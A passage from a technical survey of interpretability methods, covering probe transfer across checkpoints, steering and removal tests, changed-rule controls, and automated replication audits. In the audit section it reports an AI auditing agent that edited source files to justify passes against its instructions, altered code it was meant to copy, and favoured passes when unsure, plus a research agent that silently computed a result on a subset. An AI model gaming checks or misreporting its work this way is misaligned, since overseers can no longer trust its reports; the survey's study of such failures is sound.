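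*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such shifts in a study of 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. The average change in activations over the first five tokens of unrelated web text was enough to reveal the subject. An AI agent with access to these traces identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

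If a probe's positive examples come from a fine-tuned model and its negative ones from the base model, the probe can score perfectly by recognising which model produced the activation. Both kinds of example should come from the same checkpoint. A probe that separates the two models on unrelated text is probably detecting the shift caused by fine-tuning. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this bias, though the model sometimes learned its intended subject less well.

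A probe should also pass a test on the network it was fitted to before anyone applies it to a new one. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted truth probes on 1,600 statements and kept only layers with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on the training data. This is a weak gate, since an unconstrained probe can memorise its training data. The researchers did constrain their probes, and they also report scores on held-out statements for the layers they kept, which is the better test.

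In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) used old probes to save time. Their probes read a model's activations on a question and predict how often the model will answer correctly, which takes about 3 minutes per checkpoint instead of nearly an hour. They compared two large, non-linear designs. The LoRA probe adds small learned changes to the model's own weights, and the submodel probe is a separate small transformer that reads activations from many layers.

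| Probe and model | AUROC at its own checkpoint | AUROC at the last checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, OLMo 3 7B, from step 200,000 | 0.674 | 0.568 |
| Submodel, OLMo 3 7B, from step 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| Submodel, Apertus 8B, from step 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 |

Submodel probes scored between 0.716 and 0.768 across all the later checkpoints of Apertus. The LoRA probe declined, plausibly because its changes had been fitted to weights that later training altered.

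A probe's errors can grow while its AUROC stays stable, though. The squared error of the Apertus probe rose from 0.080 to 0.138 by the last checkpoint. A probe refit at that checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so about half of the increase came from using the old probe. The researchers also added random noise to the weights of an OLMo checkpoint. The model's real score fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the predicted score fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, and the AUROC barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.760.

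Liu and colleagues suggest that the link between activations and correct answers is an invariant property of the architecture. I think it more likely that the probe judges difficulty from the question's wording. Hard questions tend to stay hard, so such a probe would also rank questions well at every checkpoint and underestimate the damage from noise. The baselines were a linear probe and the model's loss, which don't test this explanation, but a transformer of the same size that reads only the question would test it.

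### The same information, a different answer

Laubrock tested how probes are affected by post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The study compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a human or an AI.

The study measures success with d′, which is √2 × z(AUROC), where z converts a probability to a position on the normal curve. Chance performance gives a d′ of 0, an AUROC of 0.76 gives 1, and an AUROC of 0.92 gives 2. A negative d′ means the ranking is backwards.

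Linear probes separated the texts well in every model, with a median d′ between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the type of text. The models' own answers were often near or below chance, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average. Word-frequency classifiers did about as well as the probes, so the information the models failed to use in their answers was mostly ordinary vocabulary and style.

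Laubrock trained probes on one version of each model and tested them on the other to see whether post-training had changed the activations. The average loss was at most 0.15 at every depth for activations at the text itself. It was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the layers at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

For the textbook and newspaper texts, the small loss at the text positions is weak evidence because most of the probes had saturated. The chat messages are a better test, and the largest loss there was 0.16. The study also rescaled each version's activations with that version's own averages, which removes any constant shift. A frozen probe used in an alarm wouldn't have this correction.

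Some of the information at the last position was lost. Refit probes also did worse there after post-training, by as much as 0.90, on at least one type of text in four of the six model families.

Activation patching gives more direct evidence about where the change is. The researcher runs one version of the model and replaces its activations at chosen positions with the other version's. These are the d′ values of Apertus's answers on textbook summaries, with activations replaced at layer 16 of 32.

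| Version receiving the activations | No replacement | Text positions replaced | Question positions replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

Replacing the text activations made almost no difference, while replacing those of the question that follows the text carried over the whole effect of fine-tuning. OLMo 2 gave the same pattern. This fits the idea that fine-tuning left the text's representation alone and changed how the model uses it, but there are several qualifications:

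- By layer 16, the question positions have already taken in information from the text in the layers below. Replacing the text activations at that point comes too late to undo this.
- When Laubrock repeated the test at 12 depths, text activations in the lower layers of Apertus carried between 22% and 64% of the difference, depending on layer and direction. In OLMo 2 they carried none.
- The base version fell to −0.42, far below the fine-tuned version's −0.04. The mixed network therefore did something that neither version does by itself.
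- Patching locates the difference at a given layer, but not the computation that produced it, and only two models were tested this way on authorship.

Another test, on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", shows more clearly that probes can miss a large change in a model's answers. Refit probes judged the truth of these statements perfectly or almost perfectly both before and after post-training. In its own answers, however, the base version of Apertus ranked false statements above true ones (a score of −0.88), and fine-tuning raised the score to 4.54, the highest the test allows.

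A probe trained on simple statements without "not" scored −1.43 on negated statements in the base version of Apertus and 3.05 after fine-tuning. In OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned version's layer 12 activations for the statement alone gave the base version 82% of the improvement. The representation of negation had changed there. Refit probes couldn't detect the change because they were already at their maximum, so their results alone would have suggested that only the read-out had changed.

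In a controlled study, Laubrock also fine-tuned copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations, adding 1,994 news articles for some copies, with correct or random labels for whether an AI had written them. Correct labels raised d′ on the newspaper segments to 2.18, compared with −0.06 for random labels. They made judgements of the chat messages worse (−0.58 compared with −0.21), because the features that mark AI writing in news tend to mark human writing in chats. Fine-tuning on the conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline that OLMo 2's official fine-tuning caused, so the source of that decline is still unknown.

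For newspaper segments, probes transferred between the base model and copies trained on correct or random labels almost without loss at the text positions. At the answer position, the loss was 2.09 after training on correct labels and 0.86 after training on random ones, even though training on random labels hardly changed the answers. An old probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that a model has gained or lost an ability.

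## Interventions that test whether the network uses what the probe finds

Researchers test whether a network uses what a probe decodes by changing the activation, running the remaining layers and checking the output. If the toy network uses its running total, changing that total should produce the output that follows arithmetically from the new total.

### Changing the total inside the toy network

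Suppose a linear probe correctly reads a total of 2 after 3, 5, 6, 2, and the researcher wants the network to behave as if the total were 5. The probe has one row of weights for each total. The difference between the rows for 5 and 2, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d. The researcher replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + (m₅ − h·d)d

where m₅ is the average of h·d over sequences whose total really is 5. This gives the activation a typical value for 5 along d and leaves everything perpendicular to d alone.

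| Change to the activation (invented results, true total 2) | Output 5 | Output 2 | Other outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Along the probe's direction | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| Along random directions, same length | 1% | 96% | 3% |
| Along the direction of a probe fitted to shuffled labels, same length | 2% | 93% | 5% |

These results would be good evidence that the later layers use this direction as a total, because the output becomes 5 and not just something other than 2. A change that only scrambled the computation would spread the outputs over all seven numbers, and about 14% would be 5.

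The outputs at later positions provide another test. If the network carries its total forward from one position to the next, the change should add 3 to every later total. If attention instead adds up the inputs afresh at each position, the later outputs should stay the same.

Steering can succeed even if the network stored nothing useful. In a Pythia model, steering with the correct word's direction fixed errors long before the probe could reliably identify that word. A removal test checks whether the network needs the information. The differences between the probe's seven rows span at most six dimensions, and the researcher replaces the activation's component in that space with its average over all sequences. A new linear probe trained on the changed activations should then score about 14%. If it scores higher, the total is still readable from other directions, and the researcher has to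 remove those too.

If the network's own accuracy also falls to 14%, it probably needed the total, provided that an equally large change to other directions lowers accuracy less. Removing six random directions is a poor control because it may change the activations much less than removing the probe's six. If the activations varied equally in all 128 dimensions, any six would carry about 5% of the variation, but the probe's six may carry far more. A fairer control removes directions that carry as much variation as the probe's six but don't predict the total. If accuracy doesn't fall, the network may still have needed the total, because a later layer may have recomputed it from the inputs.

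### Removal and steering in language models

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested the effect of removing a direction from models that abandon correct answers when a user objects. They computed the direction by comparing activations within the same question, taking the average difference between those that came before a switch to a wrong answer and those that came before the model held firm. They set a pass mark of 0.70 for the AUROC on held-out questions, then removed the direction at every layer in three models.

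| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in switching rate, points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | below 0.70 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

In the first model, removal cut switching by about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether the model uses its direction. Three models are very few for that claim, and the interval for the model that failed the gate includes an effect of −4.8. The two Qwen results differ by 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 8, so the difference could be due to chance.

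A control can also match an intervention in the number of directions changed but not in the size of the change. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model had been instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common.

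Removing 16 features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the answer flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%. This ordering partly reflects selection, because the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they ranked features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller: removing shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The random features are a weak control, because a sparse autoencoder leaves most features at zero on any given input, and removing a feature that is already zero changes nothing.

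A better comparison in the same study doesn't use the model's sensitivity. Features chosen for both their activation and their alignment with the probe flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for those chosen by alignment alone. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which features matter unless researchers also look at the activations.

Steering results vary just as much. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a direction that decoded the truth perfectly produced no orderly change in truthful answers at four increasing steering strengths, the largest about 9% of the typical activation's size. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports a clear effect in audio-language models, which make too little use of a speaker's tone of voice. Moving an activation towards the average for one class made the matching answer more likely. The paper also repeats the test with real activations from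 other clips, which is worth copying because a class average may not match any activation the model produces.

The largest effects come from directions trained to have an effect. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared several ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. For example, they took the activations for "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", swapped their components along one direction, and measured how far the model's log odds moved from "is" to "are". One method, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts the direction until the swap produces the desired output.

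| Direction, Pythia 6.9B | Effect on log odds | After subtracting the effect on arbitrary answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

For the last column, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct answers with the unrelated words "dog" and "give". DAS learned to produce these words too, so much of its advantage comes from its own training. It even found effects in a newly initialised network. The probe's direction did best after the correction, although nobody had trained it to change the output.

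Arora and colleagues also repeated the test on checkpoints of Pythia 1B. The swaps showed when each position in the sentence became part of the mechanism, which a probe's accuracy couldn't have shown. For the choice between "any" and "some", which depends on an earlier negation, swaps at the main verb already affected the choice at step 1,000. Swaps at the auxiliary verb began to affect it by step 2,000, and swaps at the word "that" by step 3,000.

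### Changing the rules instead of the activations

A probe with a hidden layer doesn't provide a single direction to steer along, and it is better than a linear probe at computing the labels itself. Jin and Rinard (2024) changed the rules behind the labels to test whether the probe was doing this computation in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

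They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 500,000 short programs. Each program steers a robot around an 8 × 8 grid with five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Before each program, the text shows five starting grids and the grids that result, but never the steps in between. Given new pairs of grids, the network has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

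| Share of training | What the network writes | Correct programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 50% ("babbling") | Highly repetitive programs | About 10% |
| 50–75% ("syntax acquisition") | Much more varied programs | 10% to 25% |
| 75–100% ("semantics acquisition") | Equally varied programs | 25% to 92.4% |

At about 20 checkpoints, Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict, after each command, the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Their score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies. It was noisy and sometimes high during babbling, because the network's programs were very repetitive. At one point the network wrote nine pick-up commands whatever the grids showed, so the robot never moved and the probes had little to learn.

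The score fell to its lowest point in the second phase, then rose with the share of correct programs (R² between 0.82 and 0.90). This correlation is weaker evidence than the R² values suggest, because any two curves that rise over the same ten or so checkpoints will correlate.

The activations might have contained only the starting grid and a list of commands, from which the probe computed the robot's position. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations but changed what the commands mean. In the "flip" version, left and right are swapped. In the "adversarial" version, all five commands get a different meaning, so that "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left. They ran the same programs under the new rules to get new labels, then trained new probes to predict those labels from the original activations. If the activations held only the starting grid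 and the commands, a probe should learn any of these rules about equally well.

| Probe, end of training | Real rules | Flip | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the real rules, and Jin and Rinard concluded that the network had computed part of the robot's state. The early high scores also disappeared when they subtracted the flip score from the score for the real rules. An ordinary control task with random labels couldn't have tested that conclusion, because random labels don't follow from the commands.

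They later found two faults in this test. The network's prompt included the real final grid, which gives clues to the robot's path under the real rules but not under the adversarial ones. The adversarial rules are also harder, because they make the two marker commands turn the robot instead of leaving it where it was.

### A formal version of the test

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, fixed both faults and worked out when the comparison is valid. They describe the data with a causal model, which lists the variables (the starting grid, the commands and each later grid) and says which ones determine which. Let M be the real rules and M′ the changed ones, and let acc(A, B) be the probe's accuracy when the network learned from data made with rules A and the probe's labels follow rules B. The effect of what the network learned is

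acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Measuring this directly means training a second network on M′. The researcher can avoid that if

acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

The second condition means that acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), which takes less work to measure, can't be larger than the effect, so if this difference is positive, the effect is too. The first condition guarantees the same result when the two sets of rules are swapped. Both conditions hold if the two sets of rules are symmetric with respect to learning, so Jin and Rinard rotated the meanings of "turn right", "turn left" and "move" and left the marker commands unchanged. They also used random programs and replaced the final grid in the prompt with the starting one.

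The difference was still positive, at about 12 points for a probe with one hidden layer and 15 for one with two. These figures are for steps 6 to 10 of a program, whose grids could have appeared as final grids in training. For earlier and later steps, the probes were more accurate (52% and 58%, compared with 48% and 51%), but the differences were only about 4 and 7 points, which is weaker evidence that the network had learned anything.

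When Jin and Rinard only swapped left and right, the difference was around zero. They explain that the new path is usually a reflection of the real one, so the labels are too similar. I think this casts doubt on the flip column in the earlier table, because the same swap gave no difference once the final grid was gone from the prompt. The clues in that grid may have caused the earlier gaps.

The toy network has an equivalent problem. If the changed rule counts every input three times, the new total is three times the old one modulo 7. A probe can fit it by rearranging its seven rows and will get exactly the same score. A better rule counts each 1 as 2 and each 2 as 1. The new total then depends on how many 1s and 2s the sequence contains, which can't be determined from the old total, and the new rule is as hard to learn as the original.

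Even a clear difference in this test doesn't show that the network uses its total, because nobody has changed an activation and looked at the output.

### Changing too little or too much

A steering or removal test can mislead if it leaves part of the target information behind or damages something else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both faults in interventions on BERT. In "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The researchers tried to change whether the activation represents the subject ("boy") as singular or plural, without affecting how it represents the other noun ("keys"). They checked the result with separate probes trained on different sentences.

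| Method, final layer | Subject changed as intended | Other noun unaffected | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep: push the activation across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: follow the gradient of a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: remove linear probes' directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Canby and colleagues call the third column selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of that name. Stronger settings altered the subject more thoroughly but did more damage to the other noun. Gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12.

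The low score for removal may partly reflect how they measured it. A perfect score requires the checking probe to give singular and plural a probability of 50% each. If the probe picked one at random and gave it 100%, the score would be 0, even though its choice would carry no information about the subject's number. Canby and colleagues point out that their checking probes were never trained on activations without a number. Retraining those probes after removal would show more directly how much information is left.

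An intervention may also create an activation that the network never produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the horizontal coordinate of (r, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. The paper also found that three popular kinds of intervention move real activations away from their natural distribution.

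An intervention can produce an unnatural activation. A claim about the output still holds if the difference from a natural activation does not affect the later layers. But the result can be very misleading if the unnatural activation switches on a part of the network that ordinary inputs never reach.

### The right answer through the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such hidden pathways into four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The simplest kind uses added units that switch on only when a particular signal exceeds its highest value on any test prompt. The units stay off on all of those prompts, but an intervention can raise the signal enough to switch them on, and the units then push the model towards an answer.

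The researchers reran each successful intervention with the planted pathway switched off. If the answer changed back, they labeled the intervention as having worked through the wrong mechanism. They used these labels to score methods for detecting such cases. The AUROCs below are averages for Pythia 6.9B on a task where the model chooses "he" or "she".

| Planted pathway | Distance from natural activations | Clamping each neuron | Projecting, then clamping |
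| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New silent units | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Extra input to one existing neuron | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Extra input to 64 neurons | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Extra input to 128 neurons, each within its normal range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Distance measures how far the changed activation is from the nearest natural one. It did worse than chance, because misleading interventions tended to stay closer to natural activations. Clamping forces each later neuron into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This works well when single neurons behave unusually, but poorly when only their combination is unusual. Projecting before clamping moves the whole pattern towards similar natural ones, which helped here. On the same task in Qwen2.5-7B, the last row's clamping scores were only 0.39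 and 0.48.

Directions trained with DAS were especially vulnerable. When the first three kinds of pathway were present during DAS training, 81% to 100% of the directions' successes on the pronoun task depended on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%. But Liu and Chen had made the pathways powerful, so these results show only that DAS training will use a shortcut when one is available.

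In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. A version of DAS that wasn't allowed to use the most obvious directions was the exception. In one setting, the check for out-of-range neurons flagged 49 of its 154 successes on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B as suspicious. The check caught 80% to 94% of the known cases where single neurons behaved strangely, but at most 2.6% of those where each neuron stayed in range, so it can't rule out the latter.

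Swapping in real activations, or shifting activations by the difference between class averages, is preferable to intervening along a direction trained to produce the answer.

### Does every probe need an intervention?

Tiwari and colleagues hold that a claim about what drives a model's behaviour requires an intervention, and Barez and colleagues agree that high probe accuracy alone doesn't establish such a claim.

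That seems right for explanations, but an alarm can work by reading a side effect. An alarm will plausibly last longer if it reads something the behaviour depends on, because the model can't drop that signal and keep the behaviour. However, a removal test on the current model can't establish that dependence for later versions.

| Purpose | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| Detect a behaviour | Held-out sources, realistic error rates and retests after updates; no intervention |
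| Show that the network has computed something | Text and untrained-model baselines, and a changed-rules test where the rules are known |
| Control a behaviour | Steering at several strengths, compared with equally large random changes, and a check for damage to other abilities |
| Explain how the network gets its answer | Specific predicted changes in output, removal, swaps with real activations, and a check for unusual activity in later layers |
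| Show that the network doesn't use some information | Removal that a retrained probe confirms, a narrow interval around zero, and a search for backup routes |

An intervention that works through the wrong mechanism is much less of a problem when the goal is to control the model than when it is to explain it. Liu and Chen accept that unusual activity may be harmless if the claim is only that a direction can change what the model does.

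## Replications and audits of interpretability results

A probing result can pass control and intervention tests and still depend on a bug, an unstated choice or one unusual network. Other researchers can check for these problems in several ways, which catch different faults.

| Check | What a failure may mean | What a success leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun the original code on the same data and weights | Missing files, different software or uncontrolled randomness | Mistakes in the code |
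| Write new code from the description | A bug in one version, or a choice that the description leaves out | Mistakes in the design |
| Test the claim on new seeds, models or data | The claim is too broad, or the new test is too weak | Faults that both studies share |

If the toy network's labels are one position too late, rerunning the code reproduces every result, while new code will probably reveal the shift.

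One probe scored 100% at telling three kinds of reasoning apart, but it could do this by recognising the benchmark each kind came from. A second team that wrote new code but used the same benchmarks would also score 100%, so only new data would expose the fault.

### An agent that repeats other people's experiments

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that attempts all three checks. It runs on the coding tool Claude Code. It receives a study's plan, code, data and written report, and fills in a pass-or-fail checklist under three headings.

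To assess coherence, the agent checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the study justifies its choices and reports uncertainty. To assess reproducibility, it runs the code and looks for errors. Then a fresh session repeats the study without seeing the written report, so it can't copy the expected numbers. A separate agent compares the new results with the originals and allows differences of up to 5%. To assess generalisability, the agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or new data, and one successful example is enough to pass.

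Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 studies. Ten are published projects by human researchers, such as one on editing facts in GPT models. An AI research agent produced the other 20. In ten of those, the agent had to recover a known result, such as how a small transformer does modular addition, and in the other ten it investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

Three of the researchers filled in the same checklists by hand, one person per study, and took 2.2 hours on average. The agent usually needed less than 30 minutes for an AI-written study and about an hour for a human-written one. It agreed with the human on 86.4% of items for the known results and 80.5% for each of the other groups.

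Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The agent passed about three quarters of all items, and two graders who each passed three quarters at random would agree 62.5% of the time. But running the code seems to matter. Versions of the agent that were given only the written report, or were given the code but couldn't run it, agreed with the humans only about 45% of the time and marked far too many items as failed.

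The humans found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these and 51 others, which Bai and colleagues describe as issues that humans missed. Some of the 51 are differences in how to read the checklist. For example, the agent and the humans agreed only 30% to 40% of the time on whether a piece of code was redundant. The count of 51 is also uncertain, because the per-study averages in an appendix would add up to about 137 extra issues.

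### What a 90% failure rate means

Over 90% of the 30 studies failed on reproducibility and 80% failed on coherence. A study fails a heading if the agent fails it on any item under that heading in any of three runs, so these percentages don't measure how many studies had wrong results.

Reproducibility has up to 11 items. If the agent wrongly fails each item 3% of the time, a flawless study with 33 independent chances for a mistake would fail at least one item 63% of the time (1 − 0.97³³). Many of the errors in AI-written studies were also crashes that the research agent fixed a few steps later.

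A simpler explanation for the coherence figure is the item on error bars and significance tests. All 20 AI-written studies and four of the ten human-written ones failed it. That is 24 out of 30, or 80%, which is enough to produce the whole figure.

Some individual failures were much more serious. One AI-written study claimed strong support for a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly does the task, even though the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's normal performance. In another, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. One human-written project lacked the code for its probes and robustness tests, and another included a notebook that wouldn't open.

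### How 0.66 became 0.72

In one AI-written study, a research agent looked for the circuit that predicts three-letter acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 for the output scores it used to evaluate the circuit. When MechEvalAgent repeated the study, it found an overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three runs. The research agent had computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples without mentioning this, while MechEvalAgent had used the full dataset as instructed.

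Only a fresh replication exposed the problem, because rerunning the original code would have returned 0.66 every time. The human who checked this study missed it.

The difference between the two numbers is within ordinary sampling error. If the true correlation is 0.72 and each example counts as one data point, a random sample of 20 will give a value between about 0.41 and 0.88 in 95% of cases. The problem is that readers of the study couldn't tell how uncertain the 0.66 was. A tolerance based on sampling error would be fairer than a fixed 5%, but this result would have passed and the missing examples would have gone unnoticed. An auditor should therefore also compare the number of examples.

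### What an automated auditor can miss

The humans found 20 failures that the agent missed. For example, a study of instructions in several languages reported a neuron's score of +0.13 as if it covered the full task, but the score came from translation alone.

In early runs, the agent also sometimes edited source files to justify a pass, although its instructions prohibited this. Bai and colleagues restricted its file access and tracked file changes, but it still occasionally altered code it was supposed to copy exactly, or ran only some of the functions. When the checklist was ambiguous, it tended to give a pass.

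One safeguard is to compute a hash of every file before and after the audit. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents that almost certainly changes if the file is edited. This guards the original files against unnoticed edits, but somebody still has to compare the auditor's copies with the originals.

A more basic limitation is that the checklist has no item on whether surface cues could explain a result. The probe that recognised benchmarks could still run without errors, give the same score in a fresh replication and work on a new question from the same benchmark. Researchers could measure this weakness by planting known faults in a sound study and counting how many the agent finds.

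### Ten training runs of one model

One successful example on a new model doesn't show how often a claim holds. Training the same architecture several times with different random seeds is a stronger test. This is expensive for language models, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most circuit studies use a single model, often at a single checkpoint.

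*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) makes the test practical for small models. It adds nine training runs to the original one for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. The researchers trained probes for seven language tasks, including parts of speech and sentiment. Probe scores followed similar curves across seeds, starting to rise around step 1,000 and mostly levelling off by step 10,000.

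This is good evidence that the amount of readable information depends little on the seed, at least for these tasks and sizes. It doesn't show that the information is in the same layers from seed to seed, because each probe read a learned weighted mixture of all the layers. Probes could therefore score equally well on two networks that hold the information at different depths.

Answers to individual questions varied much more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement. Between runs of the same size, κ settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, two runs with that κ give the same answer about 62.5% of the time. Two networks with equal accuracy can therefore get different questions wrong, so a table of items where the probe is right and the network is wrong describes only the network it came from.

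Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training loss and drops in accuracy, so a researcher who picked one run at random would have had a one in five chance of studying an outlier. Each seed changed both the starting weights and how the training text was shuffled and grouped, so we can't tell from these runs which of the two caused a difference.

The public OLMo checkpoints are useful for studying change during training, but however many come from one run, they are still only one network.

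### When two networks have the same mechanism

Researchers need to specify what should match before they can say that a mechanism replicates. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five ways mechanisms can correspond.

| Respect | What the two mechanisms share |
| --- | --- |
| Functional | They do the same job |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
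| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region or structure in the space of weights or activations |

Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary. The others help describe how far the similarity goes.

As a test case, Trott measured how much each attention head attends to the preceding token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine seeds per size. Heads that do this strongly emerged around training step 1,000 at every size. Their position was less consistent, and in the 14-million-parameter model they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

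Curves from two seeds of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99. This is limited evidence of agreement between seeds, because curves from different sizes correlated at 0.95, and any two curves that stay flat and then rise once will correlate strongly. The shared starting point is better evidence. Trott also points out that the study measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

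A replication of a probing result should reapply the rule for choosing a layer, using validation data from each new network. A probe fixed at layer 3 might fail on a network trained from a new seed only because the relevant attention head formed in layer 4.

The number of components that control a behavior can also differ between networks trained on the same task. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then swapped hidden units' activations between inputs to find the smallest set of units that controlled the answer more than 90% of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in 19 and four in one.

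A similar test compared five language models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in their random seed. All five needed two attention heads to reach a 90% success rate, but at 95% some needed two and others three. Such counts can exaggerate small differences, since a set of heads that works 89.9% of the time fails the 90% threshold and one that works 90.1% of the time passes.

Sampling error makes this worse. When every candidate set was actually at least half a percentage point below the threshold, testing the sets on 100 prompts and accepting any that passed produced a false claim 38% of the time.

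*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that search methods can find structurally different circuits that implement the same computation. Low overlap between two circuits' components is therefore a reason to compare what the circuits do.

### Agreement across three seeds

Barez and colleagues give a formula for agreement across K seeds:

agreement = [1 / (K(K − 1))] × Σᵢ≠ⱼ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ)

Here Fᵢ is the set of features or mechanisms found with seed i, and Align measures the similarity of two sets. The sum includes each pair in both orders, so dividing by K(K − 1) gives the average over pairs.

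Suppose a researcher trains three six-layer versions of the toy network and, for each one, lists the layers where a probe reads the running total with at least 95% accuracy. The lists are {2, 3} for network A, {3, 4} for network B and {2, 3, 4} for network C. The researcher defines Align for two networks as the number of layers in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

| Pair | Layers in both | Layers in either | Align |
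| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1/3 |
| A and C | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2/3 |
| B and C | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2/3 |

The three pairwise values add up to 5/3, so the average agreement is 0.56. Random lists of the same lengths would average about 0.27, so the networks agree more than they would by chance, though three networks are too few to estimate how much more.

Align must be chosen carefully. For sparse autoencoders, Barez and colleagues suggest matching features by the angle between their directions. This works for two autoencoders trained on the same network, but separately trained networks can use different axes for the same information, so the angle between matching features may be meaningless. Attention head numbers are also arbitrary. Layers and test items are easier to compare because they have the same meaning in every network.

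Agreement across networks may be close to 1 even when the finding is wrong, if the probe on every network relies on the same surface cue.

### Many probes on one network

Researchers use the word "seed" for several sources of randomness. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the seed determines the sample of prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses 40 seeds to vary the search procedure and reports an average overlap of 0.973 between the resulting circuits. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses eight more seeds to repeat a control that removes random attention heads. The results were stable in OLMo 1B but varied greatly in Pythia 1B, where a single random control would have been misleading. None of these experiments shows whether the results would hold in a retrained network.

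A probing study should report three sources separately: the probe's seed, the data split and the network's training seed. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points between networks and 1 point between probe seeds on the same network. With N networks and P probes on each, the standard error of the average is

√(4²/N + 1²/(NP))

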